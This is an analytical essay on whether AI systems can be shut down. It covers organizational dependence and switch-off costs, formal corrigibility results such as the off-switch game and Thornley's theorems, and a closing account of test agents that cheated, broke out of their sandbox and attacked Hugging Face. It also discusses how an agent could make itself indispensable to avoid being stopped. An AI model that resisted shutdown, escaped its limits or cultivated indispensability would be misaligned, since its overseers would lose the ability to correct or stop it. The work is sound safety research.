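# Whether an AI can be turned off: the organization's dependence and the model's disposition

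## What it takes to turn an AI off

In AI safety, shutdown means that the people responsible for an AI system deliberately halt it. It is a simple safeguard, and many people think it is enough, because someone can just turn off an AI that misbehaves. President Trump has made a similar argument. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reported his assurance that we "always have something to stop them". *Can we shut down AI?* (AFP, 2026) reported that in the same month a co-founder of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, told the BBC that kill switches may need to become mandatory. Presumably, then, some AI systems do not already have one.

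Operators can often turn an AI off. When a model runs on known machines, they can disconnect it, revoke its permissions or shut down the hardware, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) acknowledge in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They add that people must notice the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and be able to stop those components without creating a greater hazard than leaving them on. Whether they can meet that last condition depends mainly on how people have come to rely on the AI.

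### Three conditions

When somebody notices a problem and wants to stop an AI system, three conditions must hold. The system must not prevent the stop. Someone must have both the technical means to carry it out and stop authority, which is the recognized power to order a halt. The organization that uses the system must also be able to bear the consequences.

Work in alignment theory, the branch of AI research that tries to make systems pursue what people intend, has mostly concerned the system's disposition toward being turned off. The central term is corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let its operators correct, change or stop it without resisting or manipulating them. The formal results concern when a system would have reason not to interfere with its own off switch. *Model shutdownability* is narrower than corrigibility and requires only that a system stop when told to and not act to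 prevent or cause the order.

The kill-switch debate of autumn 2026 was largely about how to stop an AI and who would have the authority to do it. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) asked what an emergency stop would entail and who would decide to use it. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) found it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and what would justify its use. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an AI that had escaped its deployer's control. A stop could therefore fail for lack of a quick, lawful way to carry it out, even if nobody depended on the AI.

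*Organizational shutdownability* is an organization's ability to stop an AI it uses and still deliver its essential services. Even perfect obedience in the model doesn't contribute to this ability, and using AI sparingly doesn't guarantee it. Dependence is how much an organization's output falls when it loses the AI, which can differ widely from how much it uses the AI. A company may run AI on thousands of tasks a day and lose little output without it, while a small clinic may use it for a single task that nobody on the staff can do any more.

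The difficulty of turning an AI off also depends on how much has to stop. If one model misbehaves, the organization may be able to move to another model from the same supplier with modest changes. If the problem is with the supplier, such as a legal dispute or a security breach, the organization has to stop using all of that company's models. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, describes what leaving a cloud provider can involve: rewriting applications for a different programming interface, moving large datasets, replacing identity and monitoring services, rebuilding fine-tuned components and retraining staff. Switching models or suppliers is substitution, which replaces one AI with another and leaves the organization as dependent on AI as before. Doing without AI altogether requires a manual fallback, which even a firm that can switch models in an afternoon may lack. A manual fallback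 is a way for people to do the work themselves, possibly more slowly or less well.

### What stopping costs

The switch-off cost is what the organization loses from the moment it stops the AI until a replacement or a manual process has taken over. In its simplest form it is the daily shortfall times the number of days, plus one-off costs:

switch-off cost = V × (1 − f) × T + K

V is the value of the service per day, f is the share of the work the fallback handles, T is the number of days until the replacement is running, and K is the total of one-off costs such as data migration or contract penalties.

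Take a service worth $1 million a day and leave K aside. If the fallback carries 30% of the work and the replacement takes 60 days, the organization loses $700,000 a day, or $42 million in all. If the fallback carries 80% and the replacement takes 10 days, it loses $2 million. The mixed cases fall in between:

| | Replacement after 60 days | Replacement after 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback carries 30% of the work | $42 million | $7 million |
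| Fallback carries 80% of the work | $12 million | $2 million |

These differences matter because someone has to weigh the cost of stopping the AI against a danger that is usually uncertain. Suppose engineers see a one-in-ten chance that the system will cause $100 million of damage unless it is stopped. The expected damage is $10 million. Given the same evidence, an organization that considered only money would stop the AI if the cost were $2 million and keep it running if the cost were $42 million.

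The formula is crude. It holds f constant, although staff may manage less in the third week than in the first because they are tired, or more because they have relearned the work. It also includes only the organization's own losses, although much of the harm from an interruption may fall on customers or patients. Interrupting some services is unacceptable at any price, which is why the definition of organizational shutdownability refers to essential services and sets no monetary limit.

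Managers can easily overestimate f as well. *AI Debris* (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for the loss of human judgment and expertise that results from AI adoption. Organizations often expect these capabilities to return naturally once the system is gone, but they may instead be short of skilled staff and tacit knowledge and have less confidence in human decisions. A continuity plan based on how the department worked before it bought the AI therefore uses an outdated value of f.

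### Butler, Winner and Collingridge

The idea that people might be unable to give up their machines, even if the machines did nothing to resist, is much older than AI. *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter that the English writer Samuel Butler sent to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius, describes machines as a new kingdom of life that will one day surpass humanity. It ends with a call to destroy every one of them, and argues that if this is impossible, "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". This doesn't follow, since people can direct a thing that they could not do without. Still, Butler's test of who is in charge depends only on whether people could get rid of the machines, whatever the machines want.

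Nine years later, in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has destroyed its machinery, Butler put a more careful version of the argument in a fictional treatise. Its writer says that without machines "we should become extinct in six weeks", so people should destroy only those they can do without. Two passages in the chapter *The Machines* closely anticipate the modern problem. In one, the writer warns that suddenly withdrawing steam power would cause a general breakup rather than return society to its condition before steam, because the population has grown in reliance on it. The other describes the driver of a steam engine, who is able to stop it at any moment but can choose to do so only at points that others have fixed for him. The engine does not resist, but he keeps going because his employers provide his food and warmth.

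In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner disputed the chemist Glenn Seaborg's remark that people can tear down or modify technology at will because they made it. Winner called this "almost pure fantasy", arguing that people who rely for their existence on systems they neither understand nor control are not free to change them. He suggested that people judge technologies by how much dependency they foster and prefer those that foster less.

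To learn how people depend on a technology, Winner proposed "epistemological Luddism", named after the English textile workers who broke machines during the industrial revolution. Groups would agree in advance to disconnect a technology for a time, without breaking it, watch what happened, and use what they learned to decide whether and how to restore it. In an institution, the most likely result would be "some variety of chaos and confusion", which he regarded as data about what the institution had come to need. A downtime drill, in which staff rehearse working without a system that managers have deliberately made unavailable, is similar, but managers usually hold one to prepare for an outage and seldom to ask whether they want the system back. Winner also ruled out anything that would endanger life or safety. This limit is sensible, but it prevents a full disconnection in the hospitals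 and power grids where one would most like to know the result.

Dependence often builds up before anyone has a reason to undo it. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, explained why in 1980, and the explanation now bears his name. Early in a technology's life, people could control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design was easy to change, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was plain, the design was hard to change because of what Collingridge called entrenchment: other technologies had grown up around the car, so changing one meant changing many.

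Collingridge advised decision-makers to keep their options open and to prefer choices with a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Switch-off cost is a special case, in which the decision was to rely on an AI and the remedy is to stop it. (He also called easily corrected decisions "corrigible", decades before AI researchers took up the word for the disposition of a system.)

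Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, raised an objection that any advocate of fallbacks has to answer. Flexibility costs money, and an organization cannot know how much to buy if, as Collingridge maintained, it cannot predict what will go wrong. The mistakes may turn out to be rare or trivial. On this view, a bank that pays a manual team for ten years to guard against a shutdown that never comes has wasted the salaries. Croy is right that a general preference for flexibility cannot replace an estimate of how likely the trouble is. But the objection has less force against measuring dependence, because an organization can learn a good deal about what it would lose by stopping the AI if it works without it for a day, and it can do this without forecasting how the AI might fail.

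### Dependence on AI

An AI can be hard to turn off because it gains influence faster than people can react, conceals what it is doing, runs in redundant copies, defends itself, or spreads to new machines. Most of these reasons concern what the system can do or whether anyone can reach it. Dependence, by contrast, requires only that the AI be useful, and it gives everyone who benefits from the system a motive to oppose turning it off.

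*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies accident-analysis methods from systems engineering, describes human controllers who recognize that they should take an AI offline but are unwilling to. The paper distinguishes economic dependence (the organization would lose revenue or a competitive advantage), operational dependence (critical services would suffer), political dependence (powerful investors resist) and psychological dependence (decision-makers have staked their reputations on the project). Dependence in this sense covers more than a fall in output. An executive may keep a system running to save face even if switching it off would barely reduce output, and a better fallback would not change that executive's mind.

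Sienicki and Sienicki write that an organization may keep both legal authority over a system and physical access to it, and still find it difficult to intervene because it has no workable alternative. In their account, the capacity to intervene depends on six factors: whether people can locate the hazardous process, observe it, order a stop, and isolate the components; how much important functions depend on the system; and whether an independent fallback is available. They assign no weights to these factors, so it remains unclear which one usually determines whether an organization can intervene.

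Dependence on an AI can cause harm even when the AI is strongly disposed to shut down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers an AI that tries to shut itself down inside a sandbox that prevents it from succeeding. People become extremely dependent on its help with many things, and they suffer when it eventually finds a way to shut itself down.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from organizations to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly well partly because none of them could function without human labor and thought. In their view, as AI replaces that labor, people lose influence even if no AI seeks power, and methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough to prevent it. Two of their mechanisms operate inside a single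 firm. Companies that insist on strict human oversight fall behind competitors that delegate more to AI. Also, once a task looks likely to be automated, firms and workers stop investing in the human skill, so people's ability to do the task without AI starts to decline before AI has taken it over.

This is a theory about where incentives lead, and it rests on a contestable premise. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. Outages, bans and withdrawn products are small interruptions, and each gives an organization some reason to rebuild the skills it had let lapse, though whether organizations do so is an empirical question.

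Drawing on the study of national AI policy, Tran distinguishes two capacities. "Authoritative corrigibility" is an institution's capacity to connect a substantiated challenge to a decision that can change practice. "Retained option value" is how far the institution can still change course in practice after it has committed its resources. Tran gives the example of two hypothetical hospitals. At one, an oversight committee can order the suspension of an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to provide the service without it. At the other, switching to a different system would be technically easy, but no responsible body has to consider a well-founded complaint. Neither hospital can readily change course, even though the AI has done nothing to stay on.

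### The thesis and what would count against it

These arguments suggest that whether an AI is turned off depends more often on the organization's ability to keep operating without it than on the AI's own disposition. So far the claim is only plausible, because Butler's engine driver and Tran's hospitals are invented. It needs evidence from real cases.

The strongest support would come from cases in which someone with the authority to stop an AI ordered it stopped and the system did not resist, but the stop came late, covered less than ordered or did not last because the work could not go on without the AI. Forced removals, such as the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026, are one place to look for such cases. But Tran points out that a canceled deployment or a change of supplier may result from a price shock or a budget cut, and so reveal little about an institution's ability to correct itself.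 Tran considers a tested migration, a funded continuity plan and retained expertise better evidence of a real alternative than a list of other vendors or a contractual right to terminate.

The thesis would be weaker if models in actual use evaded or blocked attempts to stop them, or if shutdown orders regularly failed because nobody could find the system or lawfully cut it off. It would also be weaker if heavily dependent organizations stopped their AI promptly and accepted the loss, since law or resolve would then have mattered more than what they stood to lose. It would be equally weakened if organizations with good fallbacks kept dangerous systems running.

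A count of cases can mislead about both the model's disposition and the organization's dependence. Models may comply today because they lack the ability to resist. If so, a record with few cases of resistance would be poor evidence about more capable models. Dependence can prevent a shutdown without adding a case to the count, because a manager who decides that the loss would be too great never gives the order.

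## The off-switch game when stopping is costly

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that maximizes expected utility, which means that it scores every outcome and chooses the action with the highest average score. Whatever its goal, such an agent can usually achieve more of it by continuing to run, so it has a reason to prevent its shutdown. This holds even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, because it judges any change by its current goal.

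Under their definition, a corrigible agent lets people change or stop it. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report that they are broken, and it preserves the programmers' ability to shut it down even as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

### The shutdown problem

To study a small part of this formally, Soares and colleagues imagined an agent with a shutdown button and set five requirements:

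- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent a press.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to.
- Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A natural design rewards the agent for its normal goal while nobody has pressed the button, and for shutting down once somebody has. The second reward is hard to set. Suppose the agent expects 10 from its normal goal and the chance of a press is 50%. If the reward for shutting down is 4, the agent expects 7 on average. By distracting the programmers it could cut the chance of a press to 10%, and even if the effort lowered its normal reward to 9, it would expect 8.5. If the reward for shutting down is 16, the agent expects 13. By provoking the programmers it could raise the chance of a press to 90% and expect 15.3, even if its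 normal reward again fell to 9. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent has a reason to prevent a press when the shutdown reward is too small and to cause one when it is too large.

The paper then examines a remedy from Stuart Armstrong, a co-author, that makes the agent indifferent to the button. It adds a correction to the shutdown reward equal to what the agent would expect from its normal goal if nobody pressed the button, minus what it would expect from shutting down. Both cases are then worth the same to the agent, so it will give up nothing to make a press more or less likely.

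But the agent also won't give up anything to keep its machinery stoppable. If it writes software to run the heavy equipment on a building site, it will leave out the code that halts the equipment on a shutdown command if including it is even slightly inconvenient. The agent may also press its own button after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails, so that watching the toss has an expected value of 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, when the agent gets 10. The correction gives the agent the value it would expect if nobody pressed the button, so it now gets 10 on tails too. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open.

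Like the code that halts the equipment, a manual fallback is useful only after a stop, so an indifferent agent would put no effort into maintaining one. Soares and colleagues also ask whether the agent should drop control of its machinery as soon as the signal arrives, which could endanger people nearby, or keep parts of itself running for hours or days to dismantle what it has built. They raise this as a difficulty in defining shutdown, but it is also an early example of the harm that switching off an AI can cause.

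### Why an uncertain robot defers

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, took a different approach. Their robot tries to maximize the human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. It is considering an action that is worth U to the human, and it has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
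- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it proceed, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

A rational human who knows U lets the robot proceed if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Acting at once is worth E[U]. The robot's gain from deferring is the difference between waiting and the better of the other two options:

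gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, because the larger of U and 0 is always at least as good as either. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human permits the good action and stops the bad one, which is worth 8 on average. The robot gets 4 more by deferring than by acting at once, even though it correctly believes the action is probably good.

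The result depends on the robot's uncertainty and the human's judgment. If the robot is certain of U, it has nothing to learn from the human and can only lose by deferring to someone who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also found that a robot has less incentive to defer when it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human is irrational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing a human of limited rationality leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

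### Adding a switch-off cost

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of the off state to 0 "without loss of generality". This is mathematically sound, because U can measure how much better acting is than being off. But it makes it easy to overlook that being off can become worse as an organization comes to rely on the robot. The extension below separates the value of acting from the value of being off. It is an original illustration, not a result from the literature.

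Let C be the switch-off cost, and let U be the value of the action compared with a stop that costs nothing. Stopping the robot now yields −C, so a rational human stops it only when U is below −C. The gain from deferring becomes:

gain = E[max(U, −C)] − max(E[U], −C)

With the same probabilities as before, the results are:

| Switch-off cost C | Does the human stop the bad action? | Value of waiting | Value of the best alternative | Gain from deferring |
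|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 15 | Yes | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 20 | Indifferent | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 30 | No | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Once C exceeds 20, nobody will ever stop the robot, even if it asks permission every time and obeys every order. The human lets it continue because a loss of 20 is better than a loss of 30, not out of weakness or carelessness.

The robot also learns less from the human's decision when C is high. If C is 0, a robot that receives permission learns that its action is not harmful. If C is 15, it learns only that the harm is no greater than 15. If C is above 20, it learns nothing, and the chance that it is about to do harm is still 20%, so it would be wrong to take permission as approval.

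The cost can even give a well-meaning robot a reason to bypass the human. Suppose the human chooses wrongly 10% of the time, whether the right choice is to stop or to proceed. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a subtler model, in which errors are more common when little is at stake.) At C = 0, waiting is worth 6.8, still 2.8 more than acting at once. At C = 15, it is worth 2.9, which is 1.1 less than acting at once, because each mistaken stop now does more damage. The organization's dependence has undermined the robot's reason to defer, though the robot's goal has not changed.

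The gain from asking doesn't always shrink as C rises. If the probabilities are reversed, so that the action is harmful four times out of five, a robot that could not ask would switch itself off when stopping is free. A higher C makes switching off worse, and the gain rises from 2 at C = 0 to 4.8 at C = 14, then falls to 0 at C = 20. The problem is worst for systems that people normally leave running, and people are likely to depend on those systems too.

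Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), allows the off state to have its own value and restates a guarantee by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt. The guarantee is that people will be no worse off on average if the system obeys a stop order, the human gives the order whenever stopping has the higher expected value, and immediate shutdown has an expected value of at least zero. If an organization would lose C by stopping and gain nothing else, the last condition fails, and the guarantee doesn't hold even with a perfectly obedient system and an attentive human. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so a fully corrigible system can still leave people worse off.

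### Thornley's theorems and neutral agents

The robot in the off-switch game defers because it shares the human's goal and is unsure what that goal requires. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley looks for agents that would allow shutdown even if their goals were wrong. These agents should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise pursue their goals competently.

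*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out in detail one of Thornley's theorems about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, prevent a press or press it. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways, that it plans by predicting its own later choices, and that it cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Such an agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably press the button if it prefers what it expects after a press.

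The agent is safe only if it has no preference between the two, and a further theorem shows that this is rarely possible. Suppose an agent's job is to make money. To be useful, it must prefer a long run that earns $2 to a long run that earns $1. In a third, short run, someone presses the button early. If the agent is exactly indifferent between the short run and the $1 run, it must prefer the $2 run to the short one, so it has a reason to delay the press. If it is exactly indifferent between the short run and the $2 run, it must prefer the short run to the $1 run, so it has a reason to hasten the press. With many possible earnings, the agent has a reason to delay or hasten the press in almost every comparison.

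This proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or would prefer whichever was made slightly better. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone with no preference between being an accountant and being a clown may still have none if the clown job pays a dollar more. Thornley proposes training agents to lack a preference in this way between any two runs of different lengths, while keeping ordinary preferences among runs of the same length.

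A companion principle, Timestep Dominance, deals with uncertain outcomes. The agent must prefer one option to another if it expects to do at least as well with it whenever shutdown comes, and better for at least one possible time. In Thornley's example, an agent can leave the button alone or spend resources on blocking it:

| | If shutdown comes at step 2 | If shutdown comes at step 3 | Overall average |
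|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | Earns 1 (90% likely) | Earns 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Block the button | Earns 0 (10% likely) | Earns 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes its overall average blocks the button, but one that follows Timestep Dominance doesn't, because leaving the button alone earns it 1 more no matter when shutdown comes. Thornley argues that the same reasoning applies to all resistance to shutdown, since resisting always takes some time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goal.

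To train these preferences, Thornley would put an agent through the same situation many times, erase its memory after each attempt, and reward it less for a run length the more often it had already chosen that length. Because the agent cannot remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose among the lengths at random. Thornley defines a preference as a disposition to choose one option reliably, so an agent that chooses at random has no preference among the lengths.

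Thornley acknowledges that such agents will be reckless. If stealing earns more than working at every possible shutdown time, the agent steals, even if this makes an early shutdown almost certain. But people can then shut it down and retrain it. The proposal also does not guarantee everything Soares and colleagues asked for. For example, the agent might not repair a broken shutdown button.

### Becoming indispensable

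A neutral agent would not spend resources on making itself indispensable just to delay shutdown, because Timestep Dominance forbids this, as it does any other resistance. But the agent could still become indispensable by doing its job. Suppose an assistant can either handle all of a department's cases, completing 30 a day, or leave some to the staff so that they stay in practice, completing 20. If its goal is to complete cases, handling all of them is better whether shutdown comes tomorrow or in a year, so Timestep Dominance requires it to do so. The staff then lose their skills, C rises, and managers become less willing to press the button. None of this affects the assistant's choice, because training has made it ignore how its actions affect when shutdown comes.

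Thornley discusses a similar problem, in which an agent builds a lemonade stand on top of the shutdown button because that is the best place to sell lemonade. Thornley is optimistic that people can prevent an agent from blocking the button by accident. That seems reasonable for a lemonade stand, since people can move the button. Dependence is harder to avoid this way, because it comes from the usefulness that led people to install the agent. A better remedy is to include the staff's ability to work unaided in the agent's goal, so that taking all the cases no longer scores higher. Managers would do best to make this change early, while they can still manage without the agent.

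Unlike an agent that is merely neutral about shutdown, the robot in the off-switch game has a reason to preserve people's fallback, because it shares their goals and counts the human's losses as its own. Waiting is worth 8 to it when C is 0 but only 5 when C is 15, so it would sacrifice up to 3 units of value to keep C at 0, for instance by leaving some cases to the staff.

Whether becoming indispensable counts as manipulation depends on why the agent does it and what it tells people. Soares and colleagues model a manipulative action as one that the agent gives something up to take and that makes people less likely to press the shutdown button, but they warn that this description is neither necessary nor sufficient. An agent that takes extra care to build obedient subagents may make a press less likely by reassuring its programmers, and nobody would call that manipulation. An employee whose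 excellent work nobody else can do and one who keeps the passwords secret are both hard to dismiss, but only the second has tried to be. By this standard, an AI manipulates people if it takes on work because this will deter them from stopping it, or if it conceals that their fallback is deteriorating. If it does neither, the fault lies in how the organization has arranged its work, though stopping the AI is just as hard.

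An agent with a motive to survive could exploit this ambiguity by making itself indispensable, which requires no disobedience and looks like good service. In the example, an agent that raised C from 0 to above 20 would make its harmful actions completely safe from interruption. Its operators would find the motive hard to detect, since the agent might have done the same things just to be helpful.

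Current formal safeguards could miss this. Nayebi's design gives an assistant five objectives in strict order of priority, beginning with deference to the human and preserving access to the off switch. The switch counts as functional if an order to stop would turn the assistant off, so the assistant could fully satisfy this objective even as C rose so high that no one would give the order. A lower objective, which still ranks above the assistant's ordinary task, penalizes changes to a list of conditions chosen by the designer. The list could include the staff's ability to work without AI. But the penalty compares the world before and after a single step, so it might barely register skills that fade over months.

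### An AI whose goal is to shut down

Another proposal is to make shutdown the AI's main goal. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, describe such a goal as a tripwire, because an AI that becomes capable enough to escape human control would shut itself down without doing harm. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* develops the idea with two nested sandboxes, which restrict what software can do. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous capability would let the AI escape it and reach an off button just outside. Until it can escape, the AI works on a secondary task, or earns its shutdown by doing that task well.

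An AI is most likely to shut itself down late, after people have come to depend on it, if its method of doing so inherently takes a long time. *Shutdown Safety Valves* therefore recommends puzzles that an AI will either solve at once or never solve. If the damage from a late shutdown was not too immediate, people might substitute an earlier, slightly less capable AI, but the substitute could fail for the same reason. If a widely publicized discovery had shown the first AI how to shut itself down, its predecessors might be able to use it too.

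In the extended game, this design leaves the timing of the stop to the AI, and people incur C whenever it comes. It also gives them a strong motive to undo the stop. *Shutdown Safety Valves* raises the possibility that operators would turn the system back on with a stronger inner sandbox, which would defeat the purpose. Its attempt at a formal safety proof has to assume that people stop building stronger AI once a system has shut itself down. The more an organization depends on the system, the less safe that assumption is. The paper raises a similar doubt about AIs that merely permit shutdown, since people may be tempted to keep enjoying the benefits and never give the order.

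### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad questions whether the shutdown problem is as hard as these arguments suggest, at least where it matters for existential risk. In those cases, an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe unless it obeyed a request to shut down. Thorstad argues that, without substantial further assumptions, none of the leading arguments shows that it is difficult to build a competent agent that would obey.

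An agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences. Survival may not serve those goals on balance, even if, as is commonly argued, it helps with almost any single goal. A catastrophe would also frustrate many goals, so an agent about to cause one could have good reason to stop.

Thorstad replies that Thornley's theorem about the button leaves out the request to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may generally prefer to keep running and still prefer to stop when asked. The request is evidence that something is badly wrong, and an agent that cares about human preferences will not be indifferent to defying it. Thornley could answer that training may fail to produce such an agent, which is why the proposal does not rely on one. Thorstad thinks an agent that sometimes does what people dislike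 is very different from one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar prove that shutdown can be an unlikely choice in unfamiliar situations, but they rely on the stronger assumption that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data. Thorstad objects that training shapes behavior in new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one. Thorstad also finds the existing experiments on shutdown resistance too limited to support the claim about catastrophes.

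The other half of the criticism is that neutrality can reduce an agent's performance. Researchers who trained agents by a version of Thornley's method reported near-optimal results in simple grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares collecting coins. But they scored each agent against the best possible result for the length of run it had chosen. Thorstad describes a grid in which an agent can collect more coins by pressing a button that makes its run longer. A standard agent learns to press the button. A neutral agent chooses at random between the short run and the long one, so it misses more coins on average when the long run offers more.

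This is a real drawback, but some of it is inseparable from what Thornley is trying to achieve. Thornley points out that refusing to steal and disabling the button, each done to avoid shutdown, can involve exactly the same payoffs and probabilities, so an agent that considers only those will do both or neither. Thornley also argues that neutral agents can still make long-term investments when these yield benefits at later shutdown times. How much the method would reduce performance in practice therefore depends on how often useful work requires an agent to prolong its own run.

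If Thorstad is right that agents which care about human preferences will heed an emphatic request, the organization's willingness to make that request matters more, and a high C reduces that willingness.

### If the system resists

The main reply to the organizational thesis is that an affordable stop is useless if the system prevents it. A company can keep its manual team in perfect practice and still be unable to turn off an AI that has disabled the switch. The example shows how the two conditions interact. The figures are the average value to the human:

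| | Stopping is free | Stopping costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot waits for the human | 8 | 4 |
| The robot bypasses the human | 4 | 4 |

Eliminating the switch-off cost of 20 and making the robot defer are worth 4 together, but neither is worth anything alone. Judging by this table alone, the objection to working only on the switch-off cost applies equally to working only on the model's disposition.

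The balance changes when the possible harm is much larger. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 20 and C stays at 20, a human whose robot defers will stop the harmful action without hesitation, and the average value is 4. If the robot bypasses the human, the average is −192. For harms on this scale, the robot's disposition matters far more than a moderate switch-off cost. The organizational thesis is about which obstacle *more often* determines whether people stop an AI. Someone mainly worried about rare catastrophes can accept that thesis and still think most of the effort should go into the system's disposition.

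Even then, dependence matters, because a real manager, unlike the human in the game, has to act on suspicion. Suppose the action is worth 10 if the system is sound and −1,000 if it is not. A manager who compares expected values will stop the system at about a 1% chance that it is unsound if stopping loses nothing, at about 3% if stopping loses 20, and only at about 21% if stopping loses 200. Gathering the evidence needed to reach a higher threshold takes time, and a system that is disposed to resist can use that time to make itself harder to stop.

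## When the obstacle was the system or the means to stop it

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the servers of another company. OpenAI hardly depended on these agents. They were taking an internal test, no customer used them, and ending the test would have lost OpenAI little more than some research time. Yet OpenAI went on testing for more than three weeks after a security alert, apart from a pause of about two days, and employees of the other company were the first to act against the break-in. People can therefore fail to stop an AI even when they hardly depend on it.

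### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test would be scored.

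OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its summary in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give these dates:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know how significant this was |
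| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which OpenAI staff traced to the test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| July 5 | Agent activity had knocked out an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on July 7 |
| Week of July 13 | Hugging Face detected an intrusion, which had begun on July 11 | It removed the intruder and disclosed the attack on July 16 |
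| July 19–20 | OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity again | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face dealt with the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it. Its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. The attack had run over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

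Fortune (2026) reported that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, but Hugging Face still had to work out which ones had done damage. It used AI to do this in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work, so it switched to an open model on its own hardware. A company that has to stop somebody else's AI quickly may therefore depend on an AI of its own.

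It is uncertain how much Hugging Face's response helped end the attack. OpenAI (2026) credited the company with detecting and stopping the activity on its systems, but METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems. Agents were still active in OpenAI's network until July 19, when they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, a week after the intrusion had ended.

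Even then, OpenAI needed more than a week to finish the shutdown. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the family of research models mainly responsible, but they later found one more version and shut it down on July 29.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI delayed because it could not manage without the agents. The new restrictions came "at the cost of research velocity", and OpenAI postponed some of its most advanced training runs, but it accepted both setbacks within days of understanding what had happened. OpenAI does not explain the June 27 advice. The staff may have wanted to keep the research on schedule, but more likely they did not see the danger. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI acknowledges that it first understood even the attack itself mainly as a security issue, and only later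 as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

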